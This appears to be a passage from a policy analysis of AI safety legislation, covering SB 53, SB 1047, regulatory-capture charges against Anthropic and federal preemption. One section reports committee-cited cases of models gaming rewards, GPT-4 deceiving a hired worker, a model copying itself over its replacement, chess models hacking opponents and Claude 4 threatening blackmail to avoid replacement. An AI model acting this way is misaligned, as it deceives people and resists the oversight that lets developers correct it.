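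In their July analysis, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) used two such passages from the expert working group's report to argue that companies should have to disclose their danger thresholds. Google had written in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that the models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

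Google's document was part of the safety reporting that journalists had criticised for being late. The staff quoted it without mentioning the delay. If Google had published nothing, OpenAI would have been the only developer in that passage with a model near a dangerous threshold.

The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) was written for legislators about to vote on the final bill, and its examples of models misbehaving follow the same pattern. Five of them concern loss of control:

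- An AI system, playing a boat-racing game, drove in circles and crashed into other boats because that earned more points than finishing the race. The staff attributed the experiment to Dario Amodei, "co-founder and CEO of Anthropic", though he was working at OpenAI at the time.
- GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and pretended to have impaired vision when the person asked whether it was a bot. The source was OpenAI's system card.
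- A model that was due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was meant to go. Outside researchers reported this, and the staff did not name the model.
- Models that were losing at chess tried to cheat by hacking their opponent. Again the staff named no developer.
- Claude 4 learned in an experiment that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it indicated that it would blackmail him. The source was Anthropic's system card, and the staff called this case "even more troubling".

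OpenAI, Anthropic, or a person identified with one of them appears in three of the five examples, and no other developer appears. The staff were not campaigning against either company. The same document includes Anthropic's letter of support, and the staff's wording was slightly milder than in July, when they had written that the model "blackmailed the engineer". But a legislator who read only these pages might conclude that the most dangerous models came from the two companies that had published the most worrying tests.

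Wiener's July press release similarly quoted the working group's remark that companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories", and his office inserted "including OpenAI and Anthropic" in square brackets. The insertion was fair, since those companies had reported the jumps. But with it, the release named Anthropic once for keeping promises and once for finding danger, while xAI, which had released its model without publishing any test results, was named for neither.

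Suppose that, in the example of the invented developers Alder and Birch, a developer that tests its model and publishes the results loses 4 in bad press because campaigners quote those results. If Birch tests, Alder now earns 46 by testing (50 minus 4) and 60 by skipping. If Birch skips, Alder earns 31 by testing and 45 by skipping. The gain from skipping has grown from 10 to 14, so the expected penalty of 12, which made both developers test in the original example, would no longer be enough. Quoting a company's published test results can therefore discourage the practice that a transparency law is supposed to spread. Criticising Birch for publishing nothing would encourage that practice, if Birch cared about the criticism.

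No one has measured how large this disadvantage is, but Anthropic could evidently tolerate it. The company had endorsed SB 53 three days before the hearing, and the Claude 4 result had been public for months. Its leaders may want legislators to see such results, since they believe the technology is dangerous and the government should act. A company less sympathetic to regulation might disclose less in its next system card.

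A disclosure law reduces this problem by making every covered developer publish something. Under SB 53, campaigners can compare transparency reports from all the large frontier developers, so no company can escape attention just by staying silent. A company can still attract less attention by publishing less, because the law leaves much of the detail to the developer.

Evidence from independent testers avoids the problem more completely. The chess and self-copying examples worked without a developer's name, and the same analyses cite a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used various chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Independent researchers can also test models from companies that publish nothing, if they can get access, but they usually can't test models that a company uses only internally.

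### Who named the laggards

SB 53's sponsors avoided naming companies' failures, but news coverage did name them. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* criticized Google for its late report and described OpenAI, Google and Meta as more resistant than Anthropic to state transparency rules. TechCrunch listed xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that had no obligation to reveal how they tested their systems. People who followed the bill in the news would have learned which companies had fallen short, but a legislator who read only the committee's analysis would not.

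Some of the bill's supporters also publicly assessed individual companies. The registered supporters in September included AI Lab Watch, whose blog had called xAI's safety framework "dreadful", the Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies against one another, and the Midas Project, which tracks whether technology companies keep their promises. These groups could criticise particular developers in public while the sponsors talked to legislators about a level playing field.

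This division of labour probably helped the bill, although nobody has shown that it changed a vote. It lets sponsors stay on good terms with companies whose opposition could defeat a bill, while reporters and watchdog groups supply the examples that make voluntary promises look unreliable. But those groups still have to choose which companies to criticize. A watchdog group with a small staff has to decide whether to spend its week reading Anthropic's latest risk report or documenting what xAI has left out.

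### After an accident

SB 53 required little that companies had not already promised. The Secure AI Project and its allies told the committee that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. Advocates can argue that a law like this codifies existing practice, but that argument doesn't work for a law that goes beyond the industry's best practice, because no company is already doing what it would require.

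By the time of California's November 2026 proposals for state-set standards and shutdown orders, for example, campaigners could cite the Hugging Face break-in that July. They did not have to single out OpenAI, because it was already in the news.

The accident can't explain everything that happened in 2026, since Amodei and many employees of AI companies had been asking for stronger rules before they knew of the break-in. But it gave advocates a concrete event that nobody could dismiss as speculation, which SB 53's supporters had lacked.

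It also concentrated attention on the companies that had disclosed breakouts, all of them near the top of the Future of Life Institute's index. The lower-ranked developers may have had no breakouts, or they may have had some and not disclosed them, which California's law generally allowed. A campaign based on incidents therefore risks making careful developers look like the most reckless ones. The risk would be smaller if every developer had to report breakouts and the state published the developers' names instead of anonymous totals.

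### The Corvair

The best-known campaign to win an industry-wide safety law by criticising one company's product was the lawyer Ralph Nader's campaign for safer American cars. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) opened with a chapter on the Chevrolet Corvair, a small car made by General Motors. He argued that the rear suspension of the early models could make drivers lose control in sharp turns, and that the company had known about the problem and delayed fixing it. The rest of the book was mostly about the whole industry, including dashboards that injured passengers and manufacturers that put styling ahead of safety.

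General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologised for this before a Senate subcommittee. In September President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for every new car sold in the United States. Ford and Chrysler had to meet the same standards as General Motors.

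Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety law shows that a campaigner can use a company as evidence without pressing it to change. General Motors had already redesigned the Corvair's suspension by the time Nader's book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, appeared, so pressing the company to fix the car would have achieved almost nothing. Nader used the early models to show that a company could sell a dangerous car for years without breaking any federal safety rule. Only Congress could meet his demand, and the law it passed gave no advantage to General Motors' competitors.

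The comparison has limits. Road accidents were killing around 50,000 Americans a year, and people injured in Corvairs were already suing, so Nader could cite deaths, while AI campaigners mostly cite tests. The detectives also turned a dispute about suspension into a national scandal. Congress might have acted more slowly without them, and an AI campaign can't count on a company behaving that badly.

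Nader's example may also have been unfair. In 1972 a federal study concluded that the early Corvair was no more likely to roll over or lose control than some comparable cars of its time. Its sales had collapsed years before, partly because of the publicity and partly because buyers preferred newer cars such as the Ford Mustang. The publicity that helped to win a law covering all manufacturers had treated them unequally.

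### Evidence and pressure

In Baron and Diermeier's model, a campaign includes a demand and a threat, which helps distinguish two reasons for naming a company. A critic who tells xAI to publish a safety report or face a boycott is making both a demand and a threat. A witness who cites xAI's missing report to show that voluntary promises fail is demanding something only from legislators. xAI can't end the campaign for a law by publishing the report, and its eventual publication might even strengthen the case for one, since it came only after public criticism.

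Campaigners who cite Anthropic's broken pledge as a reason for a law are asking for a burden that every covered developer would share, whereas pressing Anthropic to hold back a model would burden it and not its rivals. Holly Elmore and an Anthropic employee could both cite the pledge this way without agreeing about whether Anthropic deserves blame.

But customers, recruits and journalists may not notice the distinction. A hearing full of examples from one company's documents can damage that company even if the witness didn't intend it, and the damage happens before any law passes. If the bill fails, only the named company has been harmed, which is the result critics of careful developers wanted to avoid.

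Campaigners can limit this by describing a specific act and naming every developer that did it. In 2025, a witness could have said that Google had published a safety report months late and xAI had published none, and that no law required either to do better. This would have answered TechNet's claim with two facts anyone could check, without judging which company was worse overall. It would also have rewarded the developers that published on time.

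A campaign for a modest law can avoid naming companies' failures, as SB 53's supporters showed. A campaign for rules that go beyond what any company has promised will find this harder, because it needs evidence that current practice is failing, and the publicly known failures are those of particular companies. The campaigners then have to choose which failures to cite, and the easiest ones to find come from the developers that publish the most.

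## Whether careful developers write the rules in their own favour

The campaign for SB 53 never had to attack Anthropic, because Anthropic supported the bill. But a company that supports a law may also shape it to suit itself. If it does, a critic who turned to legislation to avoid attacking careful developers has a new reason to attack them.

Some people accuse Anthropic of promoting strict rules to hurt its rivals, while others accuse it of weakening the rules and then taking credit for supporting them.

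### How a company can profit from its own regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and that it usually works for their benefit, because a government can keep out new competitors or fix prices when companies can't. One of his examples was American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* explains that, in this theory, politicians grant favourable rules to concentrated industries that can help them get re-elected.

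A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to a large company's costs and $4 per unit to its small rivals' costs. If the rivals raise their prices by $3 to recover most of the expense, the large company can do the same and earn $2 more per unit. The higher price drives away some of its customers, but it still profits overall from the rule unless it loses a lot of them. Safety paperwork can have this effect because a report costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million.

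In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how moral campaigners and people who stand to profit can support the same rule. Baptists want the state to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers want the ban because they sell more when the legal shops are closed. The Baptists make the public case and the bootleggers quietly benefit. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists, and a careful developer could be the bootlegger. But a company's profiting from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, and Anthropic doesn't fit the bootlegger role neatly because it makes the moral argument itself.

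*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially exposed to this kind of influence because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than the officials who regulate them. Officials who realise how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

### What it takes to show capture

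Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a volume of studies on regulatory capture, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). By this definition, showing that a company benefits from a rule is not enough to prove capture. An accuser also has to show that the public lost something and that the industry deliberately caused the loss.

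Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* discusses the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Scholars long assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep competitors out, but the volume's study of the episode found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Nolan McCarty, who also contributed to the volume, showed that when a subject is complex, regulators who sincerely serve the public may still seem to favour industry because they need its information.

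Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a law would bring benefits worth 100 at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 70. If lobbying cuts the benefits by 40, the net gain falls to 30, and the public is still better off with the law. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture. If lobbying cuts the benefits by 80, the law does a net harm of 10. This is strong capture and a reason to repeal the law, but Moss and Carpenter suspect it is rare. They also distinguish the kind Stigler described, in which established companies use rules to keep others out, from corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or removed. They think corrosive capture is now probably far more common.

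Experts on AI policy share that view. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them about how industry might capture AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The channels of industry influence they mentioned most were agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). The interviews record what experts fear but don't measure how often it happens. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage of major AI events to identify 27 patterns of corporate influence, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. That is better evidence that companies try to shape the rules, but it doesn't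 establish what the rules would otherwise have been.

Testing the definition on SB 53 requires a measure of the public interest that doesn't depend on the bill. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking at the purposes of the statutes a legislature has passed, but that doesn't work when the accusation is about how a statute was written. The best substitute is the June 2025 report by the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, since it came out before the final amendments to SB 53. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group, wrote a chapter on preventing capture for the volume that Moss and Carpenter edited. He has since joined Anthropic, which makes the report an imperfect benchmark. The job can't have influenced the report unless he expected it, and there is no evidence that he did, but moves like this make it harder for outsiders to trust expert advice.

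### The charge that Anthropic burdens its rivals

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

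The charge is strongest as a claim about future regulation. SB 53 requires documents, but every state that passes its own version adds another set of deadlines, which a large legal department can absorb more easily than a small one. A company that warns of catastrophe also makes it easier for governments to demand testing and approval before release. Sacks predicted in August 2026 that a regulatory agency, which he called "a DMV for AI", would leave models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A start-up with a single model may run out of money in a queue that a company with several models on sale can survive. Developers that publish their weights face a further difficulty, because they can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it.

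Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei (2025) gave the most specific reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for a company with tens of thousands of them as customers.

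Anthropic supported exemptions for small developers in SB 53, the opposite of what it would do if it wanted to burden small rivals. It also exceeded the revenue threshold it had helped to set. According to Amodei's statement, Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $7 billion nine months later. Even nine months at the lower rate would have brought in $750 million, enough for the full duties to apply as soon as the act took effect.

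Three trade groups, whose members include Google and Meta, took a position closer to the one Sacks attributed to Anthropic. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they objected that the bill left out small developers of powerful models. This doesn't prove that they wanted to burden start-ups, because the governor's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, and the trade groups may have hoped that a wider bill would be harder to pass.

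The exemption answers the charge as it applies to start-ups, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's large competitors. Anthropic supported SB 53 on the grounds that it would formalise what Anthropic and several rivals already did. If so, the law cost Anthropic almost nothing, while a large developer that published less had to spend money to catch up. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, that raises a rival's costs. Supporters of a level playing field want this effect, because the purpose of the rule is to make laggards pay for safety work they have skipped. In the example of the two invented developers, Alder gains 15 when the law makes Birch test too. A critic who treats any such gain as proof of capture would have to oppose every law that makes careless companies behave more like careful ones.

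A better test is whether the burden on rivals improves safety. If Alder also persuaded the legislature to require a certificate that cost Alder 1 and Birch 8 and reduced no risk, that would be capture under Moss and Carpenter's definition. Nothing in SB 53 looks much like that certificate. Its least demanding provisions, such as publishing a website address and a list of supported languages, cost every developer very little.

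Some of Anthropic's later proposals are harder to judge. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open-weight or closed, and for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation of other companies' models. A month earlier, Anthropic had told the US Senate that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it.

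Restricting distillation would protect Anthropic from cheap imitations of its products. It could also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to developers that no law covers, and no one can tell from the proposal alone how much each effect motivates Anthropic. Amodei would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities, but a start-up that caught up with the leading models would lose its exemption however little it earned. That is much closer to what Sacks fears than anything in SB 53.

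According to Kahn, Amodei told critics in August 2026 that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He also said that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends" on its content. That is right, but a company's account of its own intentions is weak evidence. How governments treat the company is stronger evidence. Capture requires a regulator that serves the company, and a company that asks for a powerful AI regulator can't be sure who will run it. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

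Companies can also use the accusation of capture to avoid regulation. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses its title phrase for this tactic. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI start-ups benefit from light regulation. His interests don't make him wrong, any more than Anthropic's make it wrong.

### The charge that Anthropic weakens the rules it praises

Many safety advocates believe Anthropic lobbies in the opposite direction from the one Sacks described. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore accuses the company of winning praise for mildly favourable statements while most of its private lobbying matches that of other developers. Her main example is SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

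Anthropic wrote to legislators in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. Its requests included stopping the state from penalising a developer before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, dropping a planned new agency, and removing a requirement for cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing power. Legislators accepted much of this in August but kept the checks on cloud customers and a smaller state board. Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but he said he wasn't certain and gave no formal endorsement. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

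Anthropic's founders started the company because they thought AI might cause a catastrophe, yet it asked California not to penalise anyone until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Other safety laws allow authorities to act earlier, as when police stop a reckless driver before a crash. Anthropic won many of the changes it requested but still didn't clearly support the amended bill, which let it look sympathetic to safety advocates without offending companies that opposed it. Critics noticed that the checks on cloud customers mattered much more to Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, than to Anthropic.

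Advocates cite a similar episode from June 2025, after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Clark, an Anthropic executive, complained publicly that the bill's fines could be a real risk to smaller companies. The bill applied only to developers that had spent very large sums on computing power, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, called the complaint misleading. Clark had used the interests of small companies to argue against a law that would mostly have bound companies like his own.

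Anthropic's defence is that nobody in 2024 knew the best way to make AI safe, so a regulator could have locked in bad methods. It pointed out that it had found ambiguities in its own safety policy the first time it applied the policy to a product. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against letting the state check whether a company has followed its own policy, because checking that doesn't require anyone to know the best method.

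Defenders of Anthropic also say that a strong SB 1047 could never have become law, so the company was trying to rescue a weaker one. Newsom's veto of even the amended bill gives this some support. But in his veto message, as reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Anthropic's amendments didn't address those complaints. Newsom then signed SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply to even fewer developers, so his stated reasons may not have been the decisive ones. Nobody knows whether the original SB 1047 would have fared better with Anthropic's full support.

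By 2025 Anthropic had moved some way towards its critics. SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody has been hurt, which is a limited form of the early enforcement that Anthropic had resisted. But it caps fines at $1 million per violation, much less than SB 1047, which allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million, and up to 30 per cent for repeat offences.

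### Who wanted SB 53 cut

A developer that weakens a bill and then praises it would probably endorse the bill only after the cuts, wouldn't object to losing the parts that restricted it most, and would leave little record of what it had asked for. The final week of SB 53 partly fits this pattern. Legislators amended the bill on Friday 5 September 2025, Anthropic endorsed it the following Monday, and the Assembly committee heard it that Thursday. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

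The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but didn't match each change to an opponent. The table compares the main changes with the passages the staff quoted from the trade groups' letter and with Anthropic's endorsement.

| Change to SB 53 | Trade groups' letter | Anthropic's endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 dropped | No mention | No mention |
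| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | Objected to any threshold based on a developer's size | Praised the exemption for smaller companies |
| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | Still called the fine excessive | Praised monetary penalties without discussing their size |
| Several kinds of critical incident limited to actual harm | Asked for more flexible reporting | Praised the duty to report incidents |
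| Disclosure requirements simplified | Welcomed less detailed frameworks | Asked for more detail about tests and safeguards |
| Attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope removed | No mention | Asked for regulators to be able to update the rules |
| Assessments of internal use made confidential | Asked for stronger protection against leaks | Praised confidential reporting |

The revenue exemption is the only change with a named author. Amodei's statement indicates that Anthropic was at least partly responsible for it, while the trade groups were asking for the opposite. Legislators may have raised the revenue threshold to satisfy other opponents, such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed the bill outright. The change also seems to have exempted very few companies, because it helps only developers that train a model above California's compute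 threshold and earn between $100 million and $500 million a year.

Losing the audits probably hurt the public more. Newsom's expert group had stressed independent evaluation, and the committee's staff noted that the audit provision matched that advice. Removing it therefore moved the bill away from the best available measure of the public interest and towards the interests of every large developer, including Anthropic. That satisfies part of Moss and Carpenter's definition, but the definition also requires evidence that a particular company intended the change and brought it about, and that evidence is missing.

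Anthropic's endorsement is mixed evidence. The company asked for more detailed disclosure and for rules that regulators could update, both of which the amendments had just weakened. It would have been strange for Anthropic to criticise those cuts three days later if it had been behind them, though the request carried little risk once the text was nearly final. Anthropic didn't ask for the audits or the larger penalties to be restored. It would surely have mentioned audits if it thought they were essential, unless it had decided not to reopen the argument in a fragile bill's last week.

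Lobbying records are unlikely to show whether careful developers write the rules in their own favour. California makes companies that employ lobbyists report what they spend and which bills they try to influence, but not which changes they request. Wei and colleagues recommend some remedies that would help, including greater transparency, more technical expertise in government, and better access to policymakers for civil society. If companies had to publish the amendments they proposed, critics could check Elmore's claim that Anthropic says one thing in public and another in private, instead of relying on her word or Anthropic's.

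Even if one assumes the worst about the amendments, SB 53 looks like weak capture. Before it, no state required developers to publish a safety framework, and the narrowed law still required one. It could have been strong capture if it had persuaded legislators that the problem was solved, since a weak law that blocks a better one may do more harm than good. But about a year after signing SB 53, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws that led to the proposals for common standards and shutdown orders, which suggests the law didn't have that effect in California.

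### Stronger proposals and campaign money in 2026

Anthropic could have stopped after SB 53 if it had wanted only the appearance of regulation, but in June 2026 it called for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI, which had opposed some earlier state bills, asked for mandatory federal rules in September. Both companies backed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills on independent assessors and auditors of AI, and so came to support a version of the outside scrutiny that legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

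Sacks could reply that the companies became keener on regulation as they became better able to afford it. Anthropic's annual revenue rate reached $65 billion in the summer of 2026, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn summarises. A compulsory test that would have been a serious expense for Anthropic in 2023 is now a minor one. Legislators therefore have good reason to be wary of any rule with a high fixed cost and to exempt models that can't do much harm, but this doesn't show whether the tests are worth having.

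Developers and their executives have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that prefers light national rules to separate state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI.

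Anthropic's donation was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, and about 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic could afford it, but the donation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company secretly wants no rules, since it could have funded the other side or kept its money. The donation fits the bootlegger theory better, because a company that expected to gain from regulation would fund politicians who supported it. It fits sincere belief equally well. Brockman's support for Leading the Future looks worse given OpenAI's public requests for regulation, although he gave the money personally and preferring national rules doesn't necessarily mean preferring weak ones.

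### Criticising a developer's lobbying

A critic who dislikes Anthropic's lobbying again has to decide whether to attack the company most likely to listen. *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests posted in 2024, described Anthropic as the best frontier laboratory on safety and was addressed to it because it was the most likely to pay attention. The list asked Anthropic to stop advocating against good policy and to be more open about its advocacy, but conceded that the company's position might reflect honest disagreement about which policies were good.

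An Anthropic employee replied that many of the requests were impossible to carry out or ignored trade-offs the company had already considered, and that public discussion with safety advocates was so hostile that he understood why his colleagues avoided it. A commenter answered that people at Anthropic kept saying its conduct would look better to anyone who knew what was happening behind the scenes, a claim outsiders couldn't check. Another said this pattern had made him look to governments instead of companies. The author later added a note calling the post a poor use of everyone's attention.

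Pressing a careful developer about its lobbying is less likely to handicap it than pressing it about its own safety practices. If critics persuade Anthropic to delay a model, the delay holds back only Anthropic. If they persuade it to support mandatory audits for every developer, the law will apply to its rivals too once it passes, and Anthropic loses little by asking for it in the meantime. Critics who worry about handicapping the best developer should therefore be more willing to criticise its lobbying than almost anything else it does. The main risk is that a bill's sponsor may need the company's support, and a company that gets as much abuse for an imperfect endorsement as for outright opposition has less reason to endorse anything.

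Critics should be accurate about a careful developer, but they don't have to be gentle. They should say which provision it opposed and what it said at the time, and admit when they are guessing about private meetings. They should also ask its rivals the same questions. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is easy to criticise partly because the company wrote letters about the bill. Google took no public position on SB 53, and a critic who reads only endorsements won't ask why.

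## The wait for a law and the risk of losing it

A company's support can help a bill pass, but does little to shorten the wait before anyone has to obey it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of what it called foundation models. A revised version of those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

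California moved faster, even though its first attempt failed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener tried again with SB 53 in January 2025 and turned it into a transparency bill in July. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Law | First proposal | Duties begin | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | June 2023 (the act itself: April 2021) | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 26 months, or 38 to enforcement |
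| California, SB 1047 and then SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

AI models changed a great deal during these waits. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. GPT-4 was three months old when the European Parliament voted and was still among the strongest models when Wiener introduced SB 1047. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent, so the increase was roughly 70-fold to 90-fold.

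The tasks are mostly software work, and a model that can program for five hours is not 90 times as dangerous as one that can program for a few minutes. But the rate of change matters to anyone drafting a bill. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since put the doubling time at about four months. If that continued, a two-year wait would cover six doublings, and a bill written with one-hour models in mind would first apply to models that could do 64 hours of work. SB 53 is already dated in this way. The Hugging Face break-in came only ten months after legislators settled the law's list of reportable incidents, and it did not clearly fit any item on the list.

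Until a law takes effect, critics still have to choose which labs to target. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, SB 53 was still a bill, and all anyone could do was complain. Winning a first law doesn't end the waiting, because each stronger demand brings another wait. If California's legislature passed the governor's November 2026 proposals as an ordinary bill in 2027, they would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring them into force at once.

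### From a company's document to a statute

While they wait for a law, critics can get labs to adopt practices that legislators later write into law. The clearest case is the published safety framework, which began as one company's document and which California law now requires.

Anthropic published the first policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities in September 2023, after a research group now called METR had developed the idea. Weeks later the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before sixteen companies promised in Seoul to do the same. Critics could then cite this promise against any signatory that was late, including xAI. SB 53 made the practice mandatory in September 2025, and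 by the following summer members of Congress had proposed a federal version.

Critics deserve only some of the credit for this, because Anthropic had its own reasons for writing the policy and governments applied much of the pressure afterwards. Outside criticism probably mattered most at the other end of the industry, where it helped get xAI to produce a document.

A legislature could also have written the duty without an industry practice to copy. SB 1047 required developers to have a written safety and security protocol when Wiener introduced it in February 2024, before Google DeepMind or Meta had published a framework. The practice did let SB 53's supporters argue that the bill codified what companies were already doing. But SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047, so it is impossible to know how much that argument helped it become law.

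California also wrote only the less demanding of the companies' Seoul promises into law. It requires them to publish frameworks but not to hold back a model that exceeds their own risk thresholds. Now that the leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause, a legislator who proposes a duty to stop can no longer say that it only holds companies to their word. Critics who ease off careful developers while they wait for a law may therefore find that fewer voluntary commitments remain for it to make binding.

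Events can still prompt legislators to require more than what labs already do. The federal bill introduced in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, would require annual independent audits, the kind of provision legislators had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier.

### Losing a law before it takes effect

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national policy and to withhold some federal broadband money from those states. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state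 AI laws from a budget bill, so the administration was using an order to pursue part of what Congress had refused to enact.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the order. EPIC made the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether either effort would produce a court ruling.

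But pressure can work without a ruling, as it seems to have in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced HB 286, a bill much like SB 53, with the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would also have required child protection plans for large chatbots. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate, though Fiefia says he withdrew it.

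The practical loss was modest, because the developers HB 286 covered already had nearly the same duties in California. The loss of protections for Utah's children, and of the incident reports Utah officials would have received, was greater than the loss of protection from catastrophe. Despite the White House's opposition, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after the executive order, and Illinois enacted its own law. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring HB 286 back.

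Colorado lost more. Its 2024 AI Act aimed to stop AI systems used for important decisions from discriminating against people, and didn't address catastrophic risk. The executive order singled it out for criticism. xAI asked a federal court to block the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging AI algorithmic discrimination regulation in Colorado Senate Bill 24-205* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups.

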